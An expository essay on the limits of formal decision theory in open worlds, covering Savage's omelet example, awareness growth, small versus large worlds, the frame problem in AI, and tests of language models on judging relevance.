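# Whether formal decision models can handle open-world judgement as people do

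## What a decision model contains and what it can leave out

A formal decision model explicitly lists the ways the world might be, the acts open to someone, and the outcome of each act in each case. It also assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to the outcomes, from which one can compute the best act. Decision theory, the study of such models, is part of economics, statistics, philosophy and artificial intelligence. Its standard form goes back to the American statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 stated axioms for consistent choice and proved that anyone whose preferences obey them chooses as if maximising expected utility.

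A decision model works only with what its builder has put into it. People regularly meet events they had not anticipated, and often seem to respond sensibly. Researchers disagree about whether a formal model could do the same, partly because they conflate several different things that a model can lack.

### Savage's omelet

Savage introduced the parts of his theory through a kitchen problem that is still popular with teachers. Briggs (2014) starts *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* with it. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened.

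The model has two states, one in which the egg is good and one in which it is rotten. Briggs defines states so that exactly one obtains, the chooser does not control which, and the state and the act together settle everything the chooser cares about. The set of all states is the state space, and any set of states is an event. Savage treats an act as a function that assigns an outcome to every state. A utility is a number that represents how much the cook wants an outcome. Savage described the outcomes only in words, so the utilities here are illustrative.

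| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | six-egg omelet: 6 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 |
| Break into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash: 5.5 | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash: 4.5 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted: 4.8 | five-egg omelet: 5 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

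$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a(s))$$

Suppose the cook thinks the egg is good with probability 0.8. The bowl then comes to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8, the saucer to 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3, and throwing the egg away to 4.84, so the saucer is best. The bowl is best only when the chance of a good egg is above 90%, and throwing the egg away is best only when it is below about 42%.

New evidence enters through Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after one has observed evidence e:

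$$P(h|e) = \frac{P(e|h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose the cook first drops the egg into a glass of water, and that good eggs sink nine times in ten while rotten ones float nine times in ten. If the egg sinks, the probability that it is good rises from 0.8 to 0.72/0.74, about 97%, and the cook should break it straight into the bowl. If it floats, the probability drops to 0.08/0.26, about 31%, and the cook should throw it away. Testing the egg and acting on the result has an expected utility of about 5.6, compared with 5.3 for using the saucer alone, so the test is worth doing if the effort reduces utility by less than 0.3.

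This very small table gives a good deal of guidance, and its format can cover more than it may seem. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg will spoil a six-egg omelet. He used four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to the culinary question. If someone objects that a ruined omelet raises the question of what to have for breakfast, one can split the act "break into bowl" into several, such as "break into bowl and, in case of disaster, have toast". Adding states or acts can address each concern, but only after someone has thought of it.

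### A guest who cannot eat eggs

While the cook is holding the sixth egg, someone mentions that one of the guests is allergic to eggs. Nothing in the table changes, because the allergy doesn't affect whether the egg is rotten. The probability of a good egg stays at 0.8, and the saucer is still the best option by the calculation, with a value of 5.3. The guest is sure to be safe only if the omelet is ruined, and the table gives that outcome a utility of 0.

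The table omits the state in which a guest is allergic, acts such as cooking rice instead, and the outcome in which a guest falls ill. Its outcomes are also too coarse, since "six-egg omelet" covers both a pleasant meal and a trip to hospital.

These gaps can also occur separately. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, an economic theory of how a person's universe of possibilities grows, collect historical cases. Columbus could weigh sinking, turning back or reaching India, but an unknown continent was an outcome he could not have listed. The nuclear chain reaction that Fermi produced in 1942 was a new act, while its outcomes, electricity and explosions, were long familiar. A missing state with familiar acts shows up in an example from Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities. A conservationist wonders whether to release a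 moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has two states: the moth eats the cactus, or it does not. It has no state in which the moth turns to native plants and becomes a pest itself. (She has also overlooked some acts, such as a targeted chemical.)

Karni and Vierø build the state space from the acts and outcomes, so discovering a new act or outcome also changes the states. Each state specifies which outcome every act would lead to, so two acts and two outcomes yield 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to 3² = 9, the original four and five new ones. Discovering a third act instead raises it to 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two according to the new act's outcome. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) uses the standard names for these changes: expansion when the space itself gets larger, and refinement when the same space is divided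 more finely. Both are forms of awareness growth, the addition of a state, act or outcome that the agent had not conceived of before.

Expansion may not be a separate kind of awareness growth. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in one's capacity to discern. In the kitchen example, this would mean that the column "egg is good" had always covered the allergic guest and the cook had failed to divide it. This view has some merit, but it makes the 6 in the table hard to interpret. If the column always included allergic guests, the 6 should have been an average over dinners with and without them, and the cook never took that average.

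A model can also include too much detail. Adding the colour of the shell would double the number of columns without changing any choice. Some coarseness is unavoidable. If the cook's world is one brown egg out of a dozen, each of its two states combines 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the whole dozen. A model has the wrong level of detail when it merges cases that call for different acts, or when it separates so many cases that nobody can work through them.

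Not every omission does harm. The Australian moth did eradicate the cactus. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people considered importing coal a reasonable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision, which was arguably right anyway.

### Unforeseen and improbable

An unforeseen event differs from a very improbable one because it is missing from the model's list of possibilities, and so has no weight in the choice however likely it is. An improbable event that is on the list can still determine the choice. If we add to the cook's table the possibility of an allergic guest, with a utility of −100 for any omelet served to that guest, and the act of cooking rice, worth 4 whatever happens, then rice beats the saucer and the other two acts once the chance of an allergy exceeds about 1.2%. A cook who had listed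 the allergy at 2% would have made rice or, more likely, asked about allergies.

Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior probability, so an event that starts with probability zero stays there. In practice this can look the same as never having thought of the event, but Karni and Vierø distinguish the two. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. The doctors were aware of both the act and the outcome but had ruled out a link between them. The combination was already in the space of conceivable states, so learning about it did not enlarge that space the way Columbus's landfall did.

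Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes a behavioural test that distinguishes being unaware of an event from being certain it will not happen. Decision theorists call an event null for a person if she is indifferent to what her acts would yield in it. Someone who is certain that no guest is allergic treats the allergy as null, but she cares a great deal about what her acts yield if no guest is allergic, and she will gladly bet on that event. On Schipper's account, a person is unaware of an event if both the event and its complement are null for her. She will not bet on either, because neither means anything to her. Such an event, in the wording of *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014), "cannot be described in terms of states in their subjective state space".

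Schipper defines unawareness as a lack of conception, which makes the cook a doubtful case, since any cook knows what an allergy is. Steele and Stefánsson define it more broadly. For them, a person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware in this sense because they had no concept of a global greenhouse effect, but so was a cook who knew about allergies and was thinking about the eggs. The broader definition is more useful for comparing models with people, because much of what looks impressive in people is their ability to use something they already knew but had not been thinking about.

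### Small worlds, large worlds and hypotheses

Savage called a situation a small world if the person in it can examine every relevant possibility before acting. *Making decisions in large worlds*, a paper on the limits of Bayesian decision theory, explains the term with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large world there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. A world can be large because nobody can list its possibilities, as in the kitchen, or because nobody can work through the list. Chess is large for the second reason. Its rules determine every possible game, but Savage thought no person could plan a whole game in advance.

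Suppose the cook wants to learn how often the local farm delivers a rotten egg, and considers only three possible rates, 5%, 20% and 50%. These rates are her hypothesis class, the set of candidate descriptions of the world among which she learns. Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the truth. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it as the assumption that the true environment has at least some probability at the outset. If the farm's real rate is 12%, the cook has a misspecified model, one whose hypothesis class does not contain the truth. She can still apply Bayes' rule, and after enough eggs she will be almost certain that the rate is 20%.

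An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and therefore smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast it with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and could in principle model all of it. The cook is embedded because her own haste and forgetfulness affect how dinner turns out.

### Two tasks, and what "as people do" might mean

Open-world judgement means deciding what matters, and what to do, when nobody has fixed the relevant considerations in advance. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) splits the modelling of such reasoning into two subproblems: constructing a model that includes the relevant variables, and reasoning within it. Expected utility and Bayes' rule belong to the second. In the kitchen example, the hard part was getting the allergy and the rice into the decision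 table, and the calculation after that is trivial.

The person who drew up the table forgot the guest, so the guest was missing from the formula's calculation too. Unlike the table, people seem able to correct such an omission, as when the cook hears about the allergy and puts the egg down.

Saying that a formal model handles open-world judgement "as people do" might mean that it reaches the same answers as people, including their mistakes, that it does equally well by any method, or that it works the same way inside. Evidence for any one of these can be poor evidence for the others. Wong and colleagues tested their system by how closely it matched human participants' judgements about sporting contests. That bears directly on whether the system gives the same answers as people, and less directly on whether people think in the way it computes. It doesn't show whether either the people or the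 system judged well.

There are five competing views on how far formal models can go. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, agrees with Savage that the standard theory is suited only to small worlds. Some philosophers make the broader criticism that no formal procedure can solve the relevance problem, which is finding what bears on the case at hand without checking everything one knows. Theorists of universal induction instead propose a single model with a hypothesis for every world that a computer could simulate. Karni and Vierø, like some other economists and philosophers, keep the standard theory and add rules for revising beliefs when a new state, act or outcome turns up. Wong and colleagues suspect that no lasting list of states, acts and outcomes is needed, because a mind or a machine can build an ad hoc model, a small one for a single situation, and discard or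 revise it afterwards.

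## The view that decision theory holds only in small worlds

Savage himself set this limit on his theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), in the chapter that introduces the omelet. He treats any plan, however long, as a single decision. A cook who decides to break the egg into the bowl, and to make toast if the egg is bad, has nothing left to decide later. Taken to its conclusion, this means that each of us should choose now a detailed policy for the rest of our lives, covering everything that might happen. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", because the task is far beyond what people can do. He thought a picnic was too much to plan this way, even with the states and acts cut down as far as was reasonable.

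Savage nevertheless built his theory around planning ahead. People who put off a decision still have to make it eventually, and Savage thought they do so by confining their attention to a world small enough to plan for. *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012), a doctoral thesis on the limits of Savage's theory, gives the example of deciding how much public money to spend on climate change over twenty years. On Savage's approach, a government would model only the period for which it has enough information and find the best policy for that period.

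This is milder than the view others attribute to Savage. According to Binmore, Savage said it would be preposterous to apply the theory at all outside a small world. Savage's son, in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), also takes the picnic remark to mean that the axioms yield optimal choices only in small worlds. In the book, however, Savage calls the principle of looking before you leap "preposterous if carried to extremes". Both readings rule out a complete decision table for a large world, but on Savage's own wording the theory is still useful there once someone has isolated a suitable part of that world.

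Savage could not explain how to choose a small world. He suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience, for which nobody can state complete and precise principles, though he noted that people have a lot of practice at it and mostly agree. He saw no harm in principle in using a larger world instead of a smaller one. Always using the largest possible world, with the entire history of the universe as the true state, would avoid the choice, but he thought that world was hopelessly vague. His theory therefore does not determine whether the guest's allergy belongs in the cook's table.

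### Where the probabilities come from

Savage's axioms require a person's choices to be consistent with one another. One of them rules out preferring rice to omelets, omelets to toast, and toast to rice. Another, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts lead to the same outcome in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is. A cook can satisfy every axiom while being 95% sure, against all experience, that every egg in the shop is rotten. Binmore emphasises this difference between consistency and accuracy. He points out that physicists keep using quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

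On his reading, consistency matters to Savage because checking for it improves one's gut feelings. Suppose the cook's first feeling is that the sixth egg has a 90% chance of being good. She then imagines the water test from the previous section. She thinks the egg would sink with probability 74%, and that she would be 97% sure it was good if it sank and 31% sure if it floated. These numbers conflict, because her probability today has to equal the average of her later ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

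$$0.74 \times 0.97 + 0.26 \times 0.31 \approx 0.80$$

She has to change at least one of her figures. Binmore assumes that gut feelings are better when they draw on more evidence, so she might keep the two later figures and lower today's to 80%. Savage similarly revised his answers to a set of choices until they were consistent, after the economist Maurice Allais showed him in Paris that they violated his own axioms.

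Once the cook has done this for every finding she might make, she no longer needs to remember all the later beliefs, because she can recover them with Bayes' rule from the 80% and how often good and rotten eggs sink. Binmore therefore describes the rule as a book-keeping tool. The cook did her thinking when she made the adjustments, and the prior probability was the result. Modern Bayesians usually work in reverse, computing the later beliefs from a prior, so they still have to explain where the prior came from.

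Binmore presents this as his own interpretation. It goes beyond Savage's passage about planning a life, which is about choosing acts and doesn't mention adjusting beliefs. He supports it with a 1957 summary of Savage's views by the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, who describe a person making snap judgements, checking them for consistency and modifying them. Binmore's account of where good priors come from is attractive whether or not Savage held it.

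It also explains why Bayes' rule would lose its authority in a large world. One water test has two results, but twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in over a million ways, and the cook would have to judge each combination by gut feeling. A faster cook could judge more combinations, but speed doesn't help with findings that nobody can yet describe. Binmore says nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

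People in large worlds cannot think through every possibility, so they sensibly think mostly about what they expect. If the egg hovers halfway down the glass, the cook has no considered belief to rely on and would be foolish not to think again. She may then reverse an earlier judgement about which of two things is more likely, in a way that Bayes' rule forbids. That would be a mistake in a small world, where she would already have considered this finding, but in a large world she may be considering it properly for the first time. Binmore counts the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as a surprise of this kind.

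This is a strong argument against the claim that rational learning is nothing more than Bayes' rule, but a weaker one against using the rule, which may work well in a large world even if nobody can prove that it must. Binmore accepts this for statisticians who choose a prior because similar priors have worked in similar problems, but their justification comes from experience, not from the axioms.

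### How a finer table changes the probabilities

Savage had a more technical worry, which arises even when the small table covers every case. Each outcome in the table is really an uncertain prospect, and in a more detailed table it would be an act with various outcomes of its own. Savage called the world described in full detail the grand world. In his example, a man called Jones chooses between buying a sedan, buying a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. How much Jones would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would want neither car if illness in the family were about to leave him short of money.

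Drechsler describes the statistician Glenn Shafer's refinement of the omelet problem, in which the guest can tell eggs less than 36 hours old from older ones. Shafer named the omelet made only with fresh eggs after Nero Wolfe, the gourmet detective in Rex Stout's novels.

Suppose all six eggs come from one box, which the cook thinks is fresh with probability 0.6. She is sure that a fresh box contains no rotten eggs. If the box is stale, she thinks the sixth egg is as likely to be rotten as good. The chance of a good egg is then 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, as it was before. Suppose also that every outcome in the original table is worth 1.5 times its old value if the eggs are fresh and 0.25 times its old value if they are stale. A six-egg omelet of unknown freshness is still worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 6, and the other outcomes also keep their old values on average.

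| Act | Fresh, sixth egg good (0.6) | Stale, sixth egg good (0.2) | Stale, sixth egg rotten (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break into the bowl | 9 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Break into a saucer | 8.25 | 1.375 | 1.125 | 5.45 |
| Throw away | 7.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 4.81 |

In the original table the best choice was the saucer, and in this one it is the bowl, although the cook has learned nothing new about the sixth egg. The choice changes because an egg is rotten only if the box is stale, and in that case the eggs already in the bowl are hardly worth protecting.

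Someone who had only the original table, and who watched the cook choose, would conclude that she was 95% sure of a good egg. That is the probability at which the original table produces the values 5.7, 5.45 and 4.81. Savage derived the general relation. Let h and g be two outcomes in the small table, with h the better one, and let B be an event. If P is the person's probability in the detailed table, the probability that her preferences imply in the small one is

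$$Q(B) = P(B)\,\frac{E[h - g \mid B]}{E[h - g]}$$

where E stands for the average of the difference in utility. With a six-egg omelet as h and no omelet as g, the average difference is 7.125 if the egg is good and 6 overall, so Q is 0.8 × 7.125/6 = 0.95. The two probabilities agree only if the average difference in value is the same whether or not B occurs.

Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies his axioms and its probabilities match those of the grand world, and a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms but its probabilities may not match. The original omelet table is a pseudo-microcosm, apart from failing one axiom that no finite table can satisfy. The cook's choices don't reveal the problem because freshness affects all her outcomes in the same proportion, but they would if there were cash prizes. Offered a bet on the egg or on a wheel with a 90% chance of winning,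 she would choose the wheel if the prize were money and the egg if it were an omelet, which violates the axioms.

Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way. An ordinary lottery poses no danger, since the value of a car to the winner doesn't depend on which numbers were drawn. But he could find no practical test for telling the two kinds of small world apart, and called this "ground for caution". A direct comparison would require the grand world, which Savage discussed only "tongue in cheek". Drechsler reports that Shafer called the grand world "an outrageous fiction" and objected that nobody could ever verify the agreement.

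In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) concluded that people construct small worlds, along with the probabilities and preferences they use in them. On his view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy that compares a person's problem to a gambler's in a game of pure chance. The argument may or may not be convincing, and sometimes a different kind of argument is better. This account fits the omelet example, where the analogy fails. In a casino, ten pounds is worth the same whichever number comes up, but the box an egg comes from affects both the egg's condition and the omelet's value. The cook can correct her decision table once she thinks of freshness, but another refinement could change the answer again.

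### When no probability can be justified

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, raise a different objection, which applies even to a table with two columns. They imagine seeing a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". These could be enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language, or objects in algebra. A Bayesian should still have a probability that all cydophines are abordites. If true and false get equal weight, the probability is 50%. But the first class could be contained in the second, contain it, be disjoint from it, or be logically independent of it. Equal weight on these four possibilities gives 25%, and neither number reflects any knowledge of the subject.

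In a more serious example, a public health official has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, in unknown proportions, and the official will face bereaved parents either way. Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational to make up a probability and act on it as if it were known. They say the same of a government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. The government's experts disagree, and a probability of 90% would lead to a different decision than a probability of 20%.

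They hold that rationality requires both consistency and justification. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless violates none of Savage's axioms, but her belief is irrational given the evidence. When consistency and justification conflict, there may be no perfectly rational choice.

When people can't justify probabilities, they usually stick with a default, such as common medical practice or peace, or choose the act whose worst case is least bad. Gilboa and colleagues admit that both methods have drawbacks. Defaults favour the status quo, and choosing by worst case can violate the sure-thing principle, as in an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. A cautious person prefers betting on red to betting on blue, since there may be no blue balls. She also prefers betting against red, which wins with exactly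 60 balls, to betting against blue, which may win with only 30. No single probability fits both choices, because red would have to be more likely than blue in the first and less likely in the second.

Gilboa and colleagues think such a violation may be more reasonable than inventing a prior. Savage came to disagree. The second half of his book studies minimax rules, which choose by the worst case. *Making decisions in large worlds* describes this half as his attempt at a theory for large worlds, but Savage said he was trying to justify standard statistical methods in terms of personal probability. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he admitted that he had not succeeded and listed minimax rules among the ill-founded methods.

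A person may also never be able to learn which of Savage's states was the true one. An entrepreneur who starts a business in one industry will never find out how she would have done in another, yet each state has to specify both results. Savage's theory also has a person rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including those that no available act would produce. The omelet table has two states and six different outcomes, so there are 6² = 36 such assignments, or acts, of which the cook can perform three. One of the others produces a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten and ruins five good eggs if it is not. If we build the states from the acts and outcomes, as Karni and Vierø do, there are 6³ = 216 states and 6²¹⁶, or about 10¹⁶⁸, acts to rank. Gilboa and colleagues find the axioms reasonable when a problem has a few natural states, like the colours in Ellsberg's urn, and much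 less so when a theorist has to construct them.

### How the standard theory's defenders reply

Joyce (2009), in *Decision Problems*, a chapter on how to describe choices formally, calls Savage's treatment the classic one and says that most economists still endorse it. The simplest defence of using it widely is that every model leaves things out, and we don't reject maps or physics for that reason. Savage defended small worlds as useful simplifications and thought one could enlarge almost any of them to fit the axioms without great difficulty.

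This is a good reply to anyone who expects a decision table to be complete, but it does less to show that a particular table is good enough. Binmore compares the situation to plane geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. That works for a triangle in a field. But if a triangle has one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round the globe from each other, its angles add up to 270°. We can tell when plane geometry is accurate enough because we can compare it with spherical geometry. To check a decision table in the same way, we would need to compare it with the grand world. Those who call the table an approximation therefore rely on judgement or past experience to estimate its error.

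Another defence is that inconsistency costs money. Suppose the cook would pay 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if the egg is good, and 20p for one that pays £1 if it is rotten. Someone who sells her both tickets collects £1.10 and pays back £1, whether the egg is good or rotten. Decision theorists call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and no one can construct one against a person whose probabilities obey the usual rules.

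The arithmetic is correct, but the Dutch book argument assumes that the cook must take one side of every bet. Binmore doubts that any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do so. A cook who declines to bet when she has no idea of the odds can't be exploited in this way either. Consistent probabilities also don't protect the cook against someone who knows more. A guest with a secret allergy could still win money from her by betting that dinner will end badly. The argument gives people a reason to keep the probabilities they bet on consistent, but no reason to think those probabilities are accurate or cover the right events.

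Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, offers a more careful defence. He argues that a person with incomplete knowledge of a situation can still apply Bayesian methods to the information she has, so in that sense Bayesian solutions exist for large worlds too. He works this out for two learning rules, but adds that showing a rule to be sound relative to the available information doesn't establish that it is rational in a larger context.

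This reply is the most defensible, and it concedes the most. The cook who allowed for only three rates of rotten eggs reasoned correctly from them. Huttegger's argument can justify her calculation, but it can't show that she should have considered the true rate, 12%.

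## The view that no formal procedure can decide what is relevant

Savage left the choice of a small world to judgement and experience because he could not state complete principles for it. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists go further and hold that nobody could state them. If they are right, a decision model will always depend on someone having already decided what belongs in it. Their argument began with a technical problem in artificial intelligence that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to make computers reason about actions in formal logic.

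### What an action leaves unchanged

*The Frame Problem*, AI researcher Murray Shanahan's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two rules to illustrate the difficulty. One gives an object's colour after someone paints it, and the other gives its position after someone moves it. Suppose a red chair is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that there is now a blue chair in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the chair is in the garden, because they leave open the possibility that moving it changes its colour. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem, which is the problem of describing in logic what an action changes without having to list everything it leaves unchanged.

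One can add the missing statements, which logicians call frame axioms, such as "moving an object does not change its colour", but there are many of them. With 20 actions and 100 properties, there are 2,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes three properties, the other 1,940 pairs each need a frame axiom, and a 21st action would require another 97.

People seem to manage with a single default, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic can't express defaults, because new information never removes a conclusion. If it is an axiom that moving an object doesn't change its colour, then adding that a chair changes colour when moved into a pot of paint produces a contradiction rather than the intended exception.

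McCarthy tried a method he called circumscription. It adds to each rule the condition that nothing abnormal happens, and then considers only the interpretations in which as little as possible is abnormal. One of his examples was a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Someone might answer that they should walk half a mile and use a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. It doesn't rule out a leak in the boat either. Nobody could list every such exclusion, so circumscription assumes that whatever the puzzle doesn't mention isn't there.

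Minimising abnormality can give the wrong answer. In a scenario that Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a target. Intuitively, the gun stays loaded and the target dies. But in another interpretation, the gun somehow unloads during the wait and the target survives. Each interpretation contains one abnormal change, so simple circumscription doesn't rule out either one.

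The computer scientist Raymond Reiter found a neater solution in 1991. He wrote one statement for each property, called a successor-state axiom, which gives every way in which the property can come to be true or false:

$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma_F^{+}(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma_F^{-}(a,s)\big)$$

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, and γ⁺ and γ⁻ are the conditions under which a makes the property F true or false, respectively. For example, an oven is on after an action if and only if the action was switching it on, or it was on before and the action was not switching it off. The 1,940 frame axioms are replaced by 100 successor-state axioms, and a new action affects only the axioms for the properties it changes. Given this and other solutions, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

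These solutions are useful to programmers, but they save work by assuming that someone has already listed what matters. Reiter's "if and only if" means that nothing except the switch can turn off the oven. If a fuse blows, the program will still conclude that the oven is on. Similarly, assuming that there is no bridge because nobody has mentioned one works in the missionary puzzle, but it is unreliable on a real journey.

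### Why any fact might matter

Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) made the wider problem famous with a story about three robots. The first must rescue its spare battery from a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, which the robot pulls out of the room. It has the bomb's location in memory but has not inferred that the bomb will come out with the wagon. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans, and it has just proved that removing the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. The third robot has instructions to separate relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant side effects to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

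The third robot fails because it has to consider a fact to label it irrelevant. A computer that held a million facts and checked a thousand of them a second would need about 17 minutes for each decision. If two facts can matter together when neither matters alone, there are 500 billion pairs to check, which would take about 16 years. Most programs avoid this by updating only the facts an action directly concerns. When such a program takes a cup out of a cupboard, it updates its records of the cup and the cupboard, but not its record of a spoon that was in the cup.

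The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty was more basic than speed. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he compared everyday belief to scientific theories, where a finding in one field can unexpectedly support or undermine a claim in any other. Whether a fact is relevant therefore depends on what else one believes and is trying to do. The cook has no reason to think Tom's bracelet matters until she also knows that it is a medical bracelet, that such bracelets often list allergies, and that Tom is coming to dinner. Fodor saw this as a fundamental obstacle to explaining thought as computation, because he took computation to work on the form of each sentence separately.

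A system can access a huge store of information without reading all of it. A search engine, for example, can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, someone has to type in the two words. Fodor asked how a mind works out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

Fodor also attacked the default assumption that most things stay the same. He called a particle a fridgeon if his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. Logicians can express this in one line, so it is not a problem for Reiter's method. But whether an action changes few things or many depends on which properties one counts. Someone has to choose sensible ones, just as someone had to leave the colour of the shell out of the omelet table.

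### How well people solve it

Some critics think philosophers have replaced the original frame problem with a different one. Lormand's (1998) encyclopedia entry, *Frame Problem*, calls their objections "merely superficially related" to the original difficulty. *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) calls Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations. These critics are right about the history, but the problem philosophers describe can be real even if it is badly named.

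A better reply is that people don't solve the wider problem either. McDermott pointed out in 1987 that people often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need. Novice chess players do this, and so did the cook who forgot about her guest. If a program needs to do only as well as people, it can stop looking for consequences early and sometimes be wrong.

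Fodor answered that this doesn't explain where people stop. A cook can't consider everything, but something must explain why she is more likely to think about her guests than about the phase of the moon. The objection is fair, but explaining a good guess is a much smaller task than explaining how someone could be sure of having missed nothing. Fodor's best evidence that people can draw on anything they know also comes from science, where it may take many researchers several decades to connect two distant subjects. That is good evidence that any fact may turn out to matter, but not that one person can pick out the right fact in a few seconds.

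Sperber and Wilson therefore ask how a mind that can't know in advance what is relevant could still form non-arbitrary expectations about it. Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars suggested one mechanism in 2005. In their model, many specialised processes run at the same time, each checking for information relevant to its own subject. The contributions that win attention go out to all the other processes, so no central process has to review everything. For example, a process that handles the guests might interrupt one that handles the eggs.

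Fodor's argument works against a program that has to prove it has considered everything relevant. It is much weaker against one that makes educated guesses, though it does rule out any simple account of where those guesses come from.

### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s, denied that skilled people guess at relevance. He argued that years of practice make certain things stand out to them, so they don't have to sort through a mass of neutral facts. A learner driver, for example, changes gear at the speeds the instructor recommended, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right and may not be able to state a rule.

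Dreyfus thought programmers could not reproduce people's sense of what is relevant with rules. A rule about which facts matter at a dinner party helps only if the program can recognise a dinner party. To do that, the program has to pick out the relevant features of a room full of people. Which features are relevant depends on a broader context, which the program would also have to recognise. Dreyfus called this a "regress of contexts".

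Dreyfus's argument is strong against hand-written rules, and the history of AI supports it. Programs that used such rules succeeded mainly in narrow domains such as chess, where the programmers knew in advance everything that could matter. His account of how people judge relevance is weaker when it comes to unforeseen events, which are the cases that matter here, because there may be nobody with the relevant skill. Dreyfus said that people then use their "background familiarity with how things in the world behave" to figure out what is relevant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that he didn't explain how they do it.

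Dreyfus also didn't object to mechanisms in general. He admired the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that past experience shapes the brain's activity so that it settles into one of several stable patterns, each leading to a certain kind of response. A computer can simulate such a system without any rules about particular situations, such as dinner parties. So even if Dreyfus was right about rules, it doesn't follow that computation in general must fail.

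Language models are the most important example. Their developers don't write rules of relevance. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and the model then calculates how much each earlier word should influence each later one. In a text of 2,000 words this is about two million pairs, which a modern computer handles easily. Dennett's third robot failed because it had to reason about each fact separately, which a language model doesn't do. *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026) reports that such models can translate "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" as "He dragged a spare chair", using only the structure of the sentence and the few real words left in it. The models use context here without explicit rules, but the task doesn't require any judgement about what someone should do.

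Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested relevance more directly. Oka gave thirteen models ten facts about a city, including an old café, a building close to collapse, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom, and asked which mattered for a walk to the library. Oka then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the delayed trains relevant. Several of the larger commercial models scored consistently well over five trials each, while the results for the small open models were uneven.

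This is some evidence against the claim that a machine needs a relevance rule for every context, and the models involved are well over a year old. But it was a single task, and Oka had already narrowed the situation to ten facts, whereas the cook's difficulty was that she had no list that included the allergy.

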